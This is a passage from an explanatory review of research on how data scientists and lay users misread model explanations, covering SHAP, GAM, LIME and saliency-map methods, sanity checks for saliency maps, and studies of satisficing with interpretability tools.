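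The data scientists' comments help explain how they could doubt a model and still approve it. Most relied on their general experience with machine learning. Others made up a story to fit the plot. One person who saw rearranged SHAP plots decided that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and white race all pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who saw the real SHAP plots, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets.

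No group rated the model without seeing plots, so the survey can't show that the plots raised the deployment ratings. Participants might have approved the model on its accuracy alone. The comparison shows that swapping the labels was not enough to make them refuse.

### What the score axis means

Near the end of the survey, respondents described in their own words what each axis represented. One axis in every plot showed the attribution score, labeled "Shap value" for SHAP and "Score" for the GAM. Respondents could consult the tutorial, which explained what the score meant. The percentages below combine SHAP and GAM users.

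| Description of the score axis | Local plot | Dependence plot or GAM curve | Global plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The top row probably understates what people knew, because the survey took about 44 minutes and a tired respondent who typed "SHAP value" may have understood more than that. The errors in the bottom row are harder to attribute to fatigue, since respondents often wrote that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels of the data points. In the bank example, that would mean reading the −14 for late payments as the applicant's predicted score.

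Someone can make this mistake and still correctly say which feature ranks third, because that only requires comparing bar lengths. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information they take from an explanation, and 19 called the direction of each contribution critical. People who mostly want to know how features rank and whether their contributions are positive or negative can use SHAP plots for a long time without learning what the values mean.

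### What experience changed

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about reading the plots was higher among people who had used machine learning for longer and among those for whom it was a larger part of daily work. Familiarity with interpretability tools, including the one in the survey, did not significantly predict accuracy after controlling for the other factors. Together, all the background factors explained 27% of the variation in accuracy.

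Confidence in understanding the plots rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), so it was a fair guide to who could read them. But all the accuracy questions had answers in the plots, so the correlation doesn't show whether confidence also identifies people who read more into the plots than is there. Among the lay participants whom Xuan and colleagues tested in 2023, those who over-read were more confident than those who didn't.

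Respondents with more experience were only slightly more sceptical. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence that the explanations were reasonable, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, although the paper calls the two "strongly negatively correlated". The correlation with confidence in the model was −0.27, which accounts for about 7%. More experienced respondents also gave slightly lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and some respondents did not fit the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in plots with rearranged names.

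### Is SHAP harder to read than a GAM?

In the survey, SHAP plots seemed harder to read than GAM plots, but some of the extra difficulty may come from the model rather than from SHAP, because the two groups saw different models. Computing SHAP values for the GAM was not feasible, so the SHAP group saw explanations of a tree-based LightGBM model. Both models were about 90% accurate. In the LightGBM model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so two people of the same age can have different SHAP values for age. A GAM built from one curve per feature gives everyone of the same age the same score for age.

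The two groups also saw different local plots. The GAM group saw sorted bars, and the SHAP group saw a force plot, which one participant in the first study disliked so much that they asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared plot designs using SHAP values throughout. They showed SHAP values for predicted house prices to 546 people recruited online, who all had at least a bachelor's degree but were not selected for knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw two of three designs: a bar chart, a force plot, or a waterfall plot, which starts at the base value and adds one bar at a time until it reaches the prediction.

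In the first of two experiments, participants made more mistakes with force plots than with bar charts, mainly when they saw the force plot first. The difference was less clear in the second experiment, which used redesigned plots. Waterfall plots gave little or no advantage over bar charts, even on questions about adding up contributions, which their design seems to suit. People who said they knew more about AI did no better, and in the combined data they did slightly worse. These participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so this result does not contradict the finding that working experience helps data scientists. The results suggest that force plots account for part of the SHAP group's trouble in 2020.

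Respondents to the 2020 survey also could not explore anything themselves. They saw only fixed plots and the output of commands that participants in the first study had commonly run. A data scientist at work could have listed the values in the employment column and found the three federal categories in seconds. Participants in the first study could do this, and only one of eleven noticed the categories, but they were new to the data and had little time. Both studies also used the same census dataset, and nearly everyone already has an opinion about how age, education and marriage relate to income.

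### The same test at a bank

For the TU Delft master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the first study at the Dutch bank ING with a credit dataset. Ten data scientists there, with an average of more than four years in machine learning, looked at a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan secured on their home. Half used SHAP and half used a GAM, and they talked through their answers in a video call.

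The thesis used much the same planted faults. It set the average age of credit accounts to the mean, 78 months, for 10% of the good borrowers, which again produced a spike. Nine of ten participants noticed it, compared with four of eleven in the census study. They did no better than the census participants on the less visible faults. Two noticed the duplicated feature, and one each noticed the duplicate categories, the arbitrary categories and the outliers. Only four recognised that it would be difficult to improve the model from 20 wrong predictions.

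Participants were also warier. They rated their understanding of the explanations at 4.9 out of 7 but the model's readiness for deployment at 2.9, and nobody cited the tool's popularity as a reason to trust it. The model was also less convincing, and some participants said its accuracy was too low, so their wariness can't be credited to bankers' professional caution alone. The features were less familiar too, and Baghele suggests that easily understood features might have led to more misuse because people would have brought their own expectations to them. People can more readily think of an explanation for a spike in age than for a spike in the average age of credit accounts.

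Five participants remarked on a problem but then ignored it or did not look further. One wondered aloud why the curve jumped, but still gave the top rating of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. Another asked whether two columns were the same feature, which they were, and then described a different effect for each.

One SHAP user suspected that the total number of credit accounts was leaking information about the outcome, giving the model information a lender would not have in advance. They dismissed the idea because the feature had a fairly low SHAP value. This was a mistake, because a low value does not rule out a leak. Baghele had also duplicated this feature, and the copy may have taken part of its attribution. In an earlier interview, another data scientist at the bank, an economist by training, said they used SHAP to learn about causality, "what is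 driving what". SHAP values cannot show this, as Dillon and colleagues demonstrated with simulated subscription data.

The thesis had only ten participants and one person coding the interviews, so it can't establish how common any of this is. But its findings make it unlikely that the missed faults in 2020 were specific to the census data.

### Novices and experts in 2026

Practitioners might have learned to read SHAP better since 2020, as it has become far more familiar. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted survival from Titanic passenger records. The researchers, who again included Kaur, classed 12 participants as experts and 11 as novices, mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. All were between 21 and 30, so even the experts could not have had decades of practice. Everyone had a SHAP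 tutorial and could also write their own code.

On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the groups read the plots. Novices went through every plot closely and returned to it before answering, while experts read one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. That explanation fits what they observed, but the groups were so small and the scores so spread out that the seven-point gap could easily be chance. Still, the experts had no clear advantage. Both groups were very sure of their answers, with average confidence of about 6 out of 7.

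The two groups made different mistakes. Novices treated the SHAP plots as the truth about the passengers and readily made up reasons for what they saw, such as that the richest class had more boats. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and thought an individual prediction was consistent with that. This was almost certainly a misreading, since women survived the Titanic at a much higher rate and another novice read the plots as showing this.

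Experts distrusted SHAP, often for the wrong reasons. When the plots showed that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, several experts blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two recognized that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The experts who blamed SHAP failed to separate the explanation from the model, as did the participants in the census study who accepted a faulty model because the plot looked authoritative.

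### Slopes and contributions

One expert in the 2026 study, who had read the tutorial, said of a SHAP value, "I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope." A SHAP value is not a slope, since models A and B in the previous section had the same SHAP value at the middle level but opposite slopes.

Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts, of Eindhoven University of Technology, found this confusion among data scientists some years earlier. They describe their study in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor. They explain that people use "feature importance" for two families of methods. Gradient-based methods change a feature slightly and measure how the prediction changes. Ablation-based methods, which include SHAP, remove the feature and measure the difference.

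Many of the data scientists they interviewed expected something the methods do not provide, and some expected one score to do both jobs. The article gives no counts for either mistake. Weerts adds that even some researchers who work on explanations think the two families are the same. She and Collaris blame the field's rapid growth and convenient software, which lets people import a popular package without learning what it computes.

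The mistake is easier to understand in someone who has used LIME, another explanation method. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs for cases near the one being explained, and uses the coefficients as its scores. Collaris and colleagues note that a reader can treat such a coefficient as an approximate slope. LIME and SHAP both produce bar charts with positive and negative bars, so a reader who switches from one to the other can't tell from the chart that the bars mean something different.

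In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 24 of 25 data scientists said that the sizes of scores from different methods are not directly comparable. But they compared the signs, and treated a mismatch as a disagreement between the methods. Opposite signs don't always mean that the methods disagree. Suppose that in the bank's model a higher balance always raises the output by the same amount per dollar. LIME, run on the raw balance, would give it a positive coefficient for everyone, while SHAP would give it a negative value for an applicant with a below-average balance. Both scores would be correct, and a developer who knew what each one measured would see no conflict.

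### Relying on a ranking despite its flaws

Developers can also misuse a plot whose flaws they understand. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had experience with interpretability tools, nine of them with SHAP. All ten used global rankings of features by average absolute score. They used the rankings to check whether a model relied on sensible features, to choose which features to examine further and to explain the model to colleagues. Several knew the rankings had flaws. One called them a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some pointed out that an average can hide a feature that is rarely present but has a large influence when it is.

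Seven of the ten came back for a second study. They used SHAP's standard ranking to answer questions about a model, then reconsidered their answers after seeing rankings by several different statistics. One of these was the range, the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. Ranking by range would have put the late-payments feature from the previous section, which has a range of 40 points, above the feature that outranked it by average absolute value, which has a range of 10.

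The extra rankings made participants less certain that they understood the model, because they saw how much the standard ranking had left out. That is probably an improvement, although the study did not score their answers. The developers had mixed feelings about the extra rankings, since they use SHAP to get a quick sense of what a model has learned and worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings every time.

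## What saliency maps show and how viewers misread them

An image classifier has far more inputs than a loan model. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and nobody could read that many attribution scores from a bar chart. A saliency map can display all the scores as an image, but different methods plot different quantities, so two maps that look alike may mean different things.

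### How three common maps work

The simplest is the gradient map. A classifier computes a score for every class it covers, such as "cat" or "train", and the map shows the gradient of one of those scores at every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described the steps for deep image classifiers. The software runs the image through the network and picks one class score, S. It then works backwards through the network to find the derivative of S with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values. Finally, it drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three:

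brightness of a pixel = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The map omits the sign of each effect, so it doesn't show whether making a pixel lighter or darker would raise the score.

Integrated gradients measure a total change instead of a local rate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, which for photographs can be an all-black image. The software blends the baseline into the actual image in small steps and computes the gradient at every step. It then averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the distance between the pixel's value and its baseline value. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches

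IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, F is the class score, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), much as SHAP values add up to the gap between a prediction and the base value.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a layer inside the network. It suits convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of each feature map Aᵏ. The average over the Z cells of a feature map gives that map its weight. The software then adds up the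 weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

In the VGG network, a common test case, this grid has only 14 by 14 cells. The software stretches it to the size of the photograph, so the soft edges of a Grad-CAM patch come from the enlargement and don't mean that importance fades gradually.

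### What a dark region can hide

A dark region may still matter to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this for gradients with the function f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect. But the output does depend on x, since it would be 0 if x were 0.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 recover this difference. On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5:

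IG = (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1

Suppose x is the amount of striped texture in a photograph and f is the score for "zebra". If the photograph has more stripes than the model needs, a gradient map leaves them dark, even though the score depends only on stripes. Engineers call this saturation. The integrated gradient of 1 doesn't show that half the stripes could disappear without changing the score.

Integrated gradients can also leave relevant regions dark. A pixel that matches its baseline gets a score of 0 because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. If the baseline is black, black pixels always get 0, even if the model identifies pandas by their black ears.

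When inputs work together, one of them can score 0 even though changing it would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Because x₁ is the smaller input all the way from the baseline, it sets the output and gets the whole score of 1, while x₂ gets 0. But setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A Shapley calculation with the same baseline gives each input 0.5, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

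In Grad-CAM, a dark region may contain evidence against the class. In an invented example with three cells, one feature map is (4, 1, 0) with a weight of 2 and another is (0, 1, 3) with a weight of −1. Their weighted sum is (8, 1, −3), which becomes (8, 1, 0) when Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The third cell lowered the score, but it looks the same as a cell where neither filter found anything.

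### What a bright region leaves open

A bright region shows where the score is sensitive, but not which property of that region matters. Saliency maps for two classifiers might both highlight a zebra's body, even if one classifier depends on the stripes and the other on the mix of black and white. Viewers tend to assume the classifier uses whatever property they would use to recognise the object.

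*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows a map for a correctly classified photograph of a train. The lines below the train are bright, which may mean that the model has learned to associate rails with trains. In another photograph, the model predicts a train where there is none, and the map highlights edges that look a bit like rails. A developer who saw only the first map might conclude that the model uses rails, but long parallel edges would explain both predictions at least as well. The developer would be over-reading the map, since neither explanation follows from it.

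A saliency map highlights a region of an image, but showing which property of that region the model uses takes further evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model had learned a gender stereotype. The model's errors and training data supported this explanation. It was misclassifying several female doctors and male nurses, and 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining supported it too. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

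### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model or training data. They proposed two tests that compare a map from a trained model with a map from a deliberately ruined model. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method can't help debug the trained model.

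In the parameter randomisation test, the researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until none remain. In the data randomisation test, they shuffle the training images' labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains real learning should change.

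Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it computes gradients back through the network, which produces crisper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM to get a sharper picture.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores almost immediately stopped matching those in the original map. The shape probably survives because the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which carries the image's own shapes into the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021),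 in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this kind of multiplication makes maps look similar whatever the model's weights. A developer who displays only absolute values may therefore see a clear bird in the map even when the network has lost most of what it learned. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

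### What later work concluded about the tests

Later researchers kept the premise that a map should depend on the model, but they found that the tests can mislead in both directions.

A saliency method can fail a sanity check because the test images are too simple. If an image shows a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map might too, because there is nothing else to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. Both guided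 backpropagation and plain gradients passed the check on these tasks.

A method can also pass the randomisation test just because its maps are noisy. The usual score measures how similar the maps are before and after randomisation, and two maps of pure noise are not similar. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that uninformative noise gets close to the best possible score, which favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. They also showed that an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the grass in a picture, the grass stays irrelevant even after the layers above are randomised.

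Binder and colleagues then blurred patches of images and checked whether each method's scores matched the effect on the model's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation test. They concluded that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that noise improves its score less. This modestly reduced the largest gap in similarity between methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version measures whether a map becomes more disordered once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

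Researchers still use the original idea. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the tests of fidelity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies a version that randomises ten randomly chosen layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several diagnostics and acknowledges its shortcomings. SplitLRP, one of the methods in that paper, produced almost identical maps before and after the network's last three layers were randomised.

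Developers can still use the parameter test as a quick check for warning signs. If a map of a picture with several objects looks the same after all the weights are randomized, they have little reason to debug with it. A pass is much less informative than a failure, and it doesn't show what a person will conclude from the map.

### Predicting a classifier from its maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues used forward simulation to test 64 people with a technical background, but did not control for knowledge of machine learning. Participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, some right and some wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through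 the network and divides it among the inputs.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and meant less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs. The maps made no difference to participants' confidence.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes, which are the cases that matter to a developer who wants to know when a model will fail. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the cases where the network rightly found the animal, but only 46.9% of those where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. On average, they expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so some of this optimism may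 have been a reasonable guess about an ordinary classifier.

The maps did change which features participants named. When asked to list the features they thought the network used, participants with maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they listed, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned general attributes such as colour and background. A map can't highlight an image's overall contrast or lighting, because these don't belong to particular pixels, but they can still affect a classifier. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspected that maps draw attention away from such attributes. We can't tell from their figures, because a higher share for one kind of feature means a lower share for the other.

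### A test with machine-learning users

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave two development tasks to people with some machine-learning experience. They analyzed results from 42 people, with only about six in each of the seven conditions.

In the first task, participants chose between two models that were both supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one properly and the other on mislabelled pictures, which made it mostly detect cars, vans and trucks. In the second task, which the researchers call counterfactual simulation, participants saw a photograph with a blurred patch and had to say whether the blurring would change a model's prediction. Participants first studied 32 examples for each task.

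Some conditions used Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Others used "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to be as informative as possible. When the task was to choose between models, the difference between the two oracle maps always revealed the right answer.

| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
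|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the condition without maps was statistically significant. The closest was a drop from 67.8% to 48.9% for people who saw SmoothGrad maps while choosing between models. Each average has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain, though it is evidence against a very large one. People who had the oracle maps during the test could in principle have chosen the right model every time, but they got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

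Participants' descriptions of the models suggest that maps can keep people from noticing patterns in a model's behaviour. In the blurring task, if the model had detected no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring did not change its prediction. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps and 33.3% of those with oracle maps. One Grad-CAM user instead wrote, "It looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern", which describes a property that Grad-CAM cannot show.

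In the model-choice task, 41.7% of people with oracle maps noticed that one model mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with 16.7% of people without maps. People with ordinary maps mentioned the mistake slightly less often than people without maps. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but these figures support that conclusion only for oracle maps in this one task.

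### Shaded words

People can misread a saliency map over text even though the shade of each word stands for its score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked lay crowd workers to rate how important the shaded words were to a model. The ratings should have depended only on the shading, but they also varied with word length, sentence length, how the scores in a sentence related to one another, and how much practice the person already had.

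These are reading errors, because the shading shows the score and people still misjudged it. The effects appeared in somewhat different forms across several tasks, languages and display styles. Two correction methods compensated for the influence of word length and repeated exposure.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi et al., 2023) repeated the earlier experiment using Wikipedia sentences shaded by SHAP values instead of restaurant reviews shaded by integrated gradients. Word length again affected the ratings, as did capital letters and a word's grammatical role.

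The same effects appeared when random numbers replaced the SHAP values. Random scores are unrelated to word length, so any effect of length on the ratings must come from the reader. The experiments also showed that a word's neighbours influence how important it seems, so words with the same shade can seem more important in one sentence than in another.

Developers might read shaded text more carefully than crowd workers do. Schuff and colleagues advise testing any such display on its intended audience before trusting it. Until someone does that for developers, printing a score beside each important word would at least let them check their impression against a number.

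### Developers looking for bugs

Developers often use saliency maps to look for faults, which is a different task from predicting outputs one image at a time. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) describes research with professional AI developers, including a study by Balayn and colleagues (2022). Maps helped the developers form and test guesses about which features a model used, and spot image areas that should not have mattered. They also helped developers see that a model can be faulty even when it classifies an image correctly, because it may rely on the wrong part of the image.

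Balayn and colleagues also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After finding an apparent problem in a few examples, developers could stop searching for other bugs. A few striking maps don't show whether a problem affects the whole dataset.

Another mistake was to treat the features highlighted in correctly classified images as relevant and those highlighted in misclassified images as irrelevant. If a train detector depended on rails, the rails would be just as bright when it reported a train on an empty track as when it correctly found one. The rails matter equally in both cases, and the false detection exposes the fault.

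Interviews with developers can uncover habits like these, but they can't measure how many bugs people miss because of them.

### When maps help

Müller's systematic review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from 52 publications up to early 2024. In the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, some benefit appeared in 55.3%, no effect in 70.2% and some harm in 29.8%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies had several outcomes. Müller warns against reading much into them because they don't account for the size of the effects. At least 61.8% of the 68 studies tested laypeople, while only 5.9% tested AI experts. Barely half reported any statistical analysis of how well people performed.

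The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little influence on the results. The task mattered more, and maps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs or biases. Müller's best illustration is a set of three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), in which participants had to predict a classifier's output each time. Maps helped them detect a bias and learn how the classifier distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help with a classifier that often confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong. Both outcomes make sense because a map can show when a model gets its evidence from the wrong place, but it looks normal when the model uses the right region badly.

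Viewers of saliency maps can miss even a classifier's reliance on the wrong part of an image. In a 2018 study by Kim and colleagues, people shown these maps could not always tell whether a classifier relied on the picture or on a caption printed in it.

Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves. In some studies, viewers agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, without becoming more accurate. Medical experts usually gained nothing from maps either, and in one study the maps led them to diagnose disease in normal images. The exception was training, where learners who saw maps as feedback while practising difficult distinctions, such as those between similar species, scored higher on a later test.

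Whether saliency maps help a developer also depends on the type of bug. Müller describes a 2022 experiment by Adebayo and others in which maps helped participants judge a faulty model more realistically when it had learned a spurious correlation, such as one between an object and its usual background. The maps did not help in this way when the training labels were wrong, the researchers had reset some of the model's weights, or the images were unlike the training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its predicted labels.

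## Why people misread the scores

Data scientists have mistaken SHAP values for slopes, and viewers of saliency maps have assumed that a classifier relies on the features they would look at themselves. Researchers have proposed several causes of such mistakes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. More time may help developers who misread a chart because they are in a hurry, but if the chart lacks something they need, they could still misread it after studying it at length.

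| Account | What goes wrong | Where the fault lies | What should help | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | People stop at an answer that seems good enough | Mostly the reader | More careful work | 119 machine-learning practitioners |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | People feel that they understand more than they do | Mostly the reader | Using their understanding and seeing the results | 147 people, mostly without AI experience |
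| Belief projection | People expect the model to decide as they would | Mostly the reader | Evidence that the model decides differently | 631 crowd workers |
| Folk concepts of behaviour | The explanation omits part of the story, and people supply human-like reasons | Display and reader | A fuller explanation and a chance to test guesses | Nobody, as this is a conceptual analysis |
| Leaky explanations | People need details that the explanation hides, and guess at them | Display and reader | Saying which questions the explanation can't answer | Nine lay people |

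### Settling for a good-enough answer

Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people reason sensibly, but within limits on their time, information and mental capacity. For example, someone ordering dinner through an app picks something popular that looks fine instead of comparing every dish. Simon called this satisficing. It usually works well, but it fails when the shortcut is a bad one.

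Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, suspected that interpretability tools encourage bad shortcuts. They ran a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, who had worked with machine learning for a little over three years on average. To take part, people had to rate their experience at only 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7. The experiment used the census records from the 2020 study of data scientists, again with the age of some high earners set to 38. Participants each had an online notebook with the data and a trained model, and answered five multiple-choice questions, including which feature to drop, what the model had predicted for one person, and which change would flip a prediction.

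One group had no interpretability tool. Two groups had static plots, either from SHAP or from a GAM, a model that adds up one curve per feature. The other two had interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, which ran on the GAM, or Google's What-If Tool, which showed SHAP values and let people edit a person's features to see the new prediction.

| Group | People | Minutes for the five questions | Self-rated effort (1–7) | Hints opened (of 5) | Correct answers |
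|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

All four groups with a tool did significantly worse than the group without one. People with SHAP plots were 17 percentage points less accurate than that group and spent less than a quarter as much time. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive features would make people think harder. People found the interactive tools more effortful than the static plots, and one What-If Tool user complained about "a ton of colors + words + toggles", but the interactive tools did not lead to better answers.

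People without a tool read more documentation, wrote more of their own code and were less confident in their answers. Kaur and colleagues conclude that static plots let people stop too early and that interactive tools wore them out. On this view, working without a tool took enough effort to keep people engaged but not so much that they gave up.

### What the wrong answers reveal

The experiment is fairly good evidence that people with tools did worse on these questions, but weaker evidence that satisficing was the reason. Each question had five possible answers, two of them correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. None of the tool groups did clearly better than that.

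The researchers also wrote three of the five answers to be tempting. One question showed the tool groups a plot for one person and asked what the model had predicted and why. One tempting wrong answer was "low income" because the intercept, the model's starting value, was strongly negative. It was meant to detect anchoring, the habit of relying on whatever one notices first. Another was "low income" because the person had never married, which would attract people who relied on a common belief about earnings. The third tempting answer was correct. The other two answers depended on adding up the bars, and only one had the sum right.

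The published counts and accuracy rates together give this breakdown:

| Answer chosen | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, not written to tempt | 55.2% | 32.5% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 18.3% | 20% |
| Correct and tempting | 4.0% | 11.7% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 20% |
| Wrong but tempting | 35.2% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% | 40% |
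| Wrong, not written to tempt | 5.6% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 20% |

The SHAP group chose tempting answers 55% of the time, compared with 39% for people without a tool. Kaur and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of satisficing, but most of it came from tempting answers that were correct. Tempting wrong answers rose by only 3 percentage points, while other wrong answers more than tripled.

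The researchers say that satisficers do not choose at random, yet the SHAP group's answers look much like random choices. Some people may have misread the bars, since adding them up incorrectly gives one of the wrong answers in the example. Others may have hardly looked at them. Satisficing fits the GAM group better because its extra errors were mostly tempting wrong answers.

The group without a tool also had different materials. Its hints included code for ranking the features and a link to a package that explains single predictions. For the question about one person's prediction, the tool groups saw the plot straight away, while the group without a tool could see it by opening the hint. That group opened about twice as many hints as the SHAP group. Because it also had some access to explanations, the experiment may be better evidence about the effect of showing people plots before they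 ask than about explanations in general.

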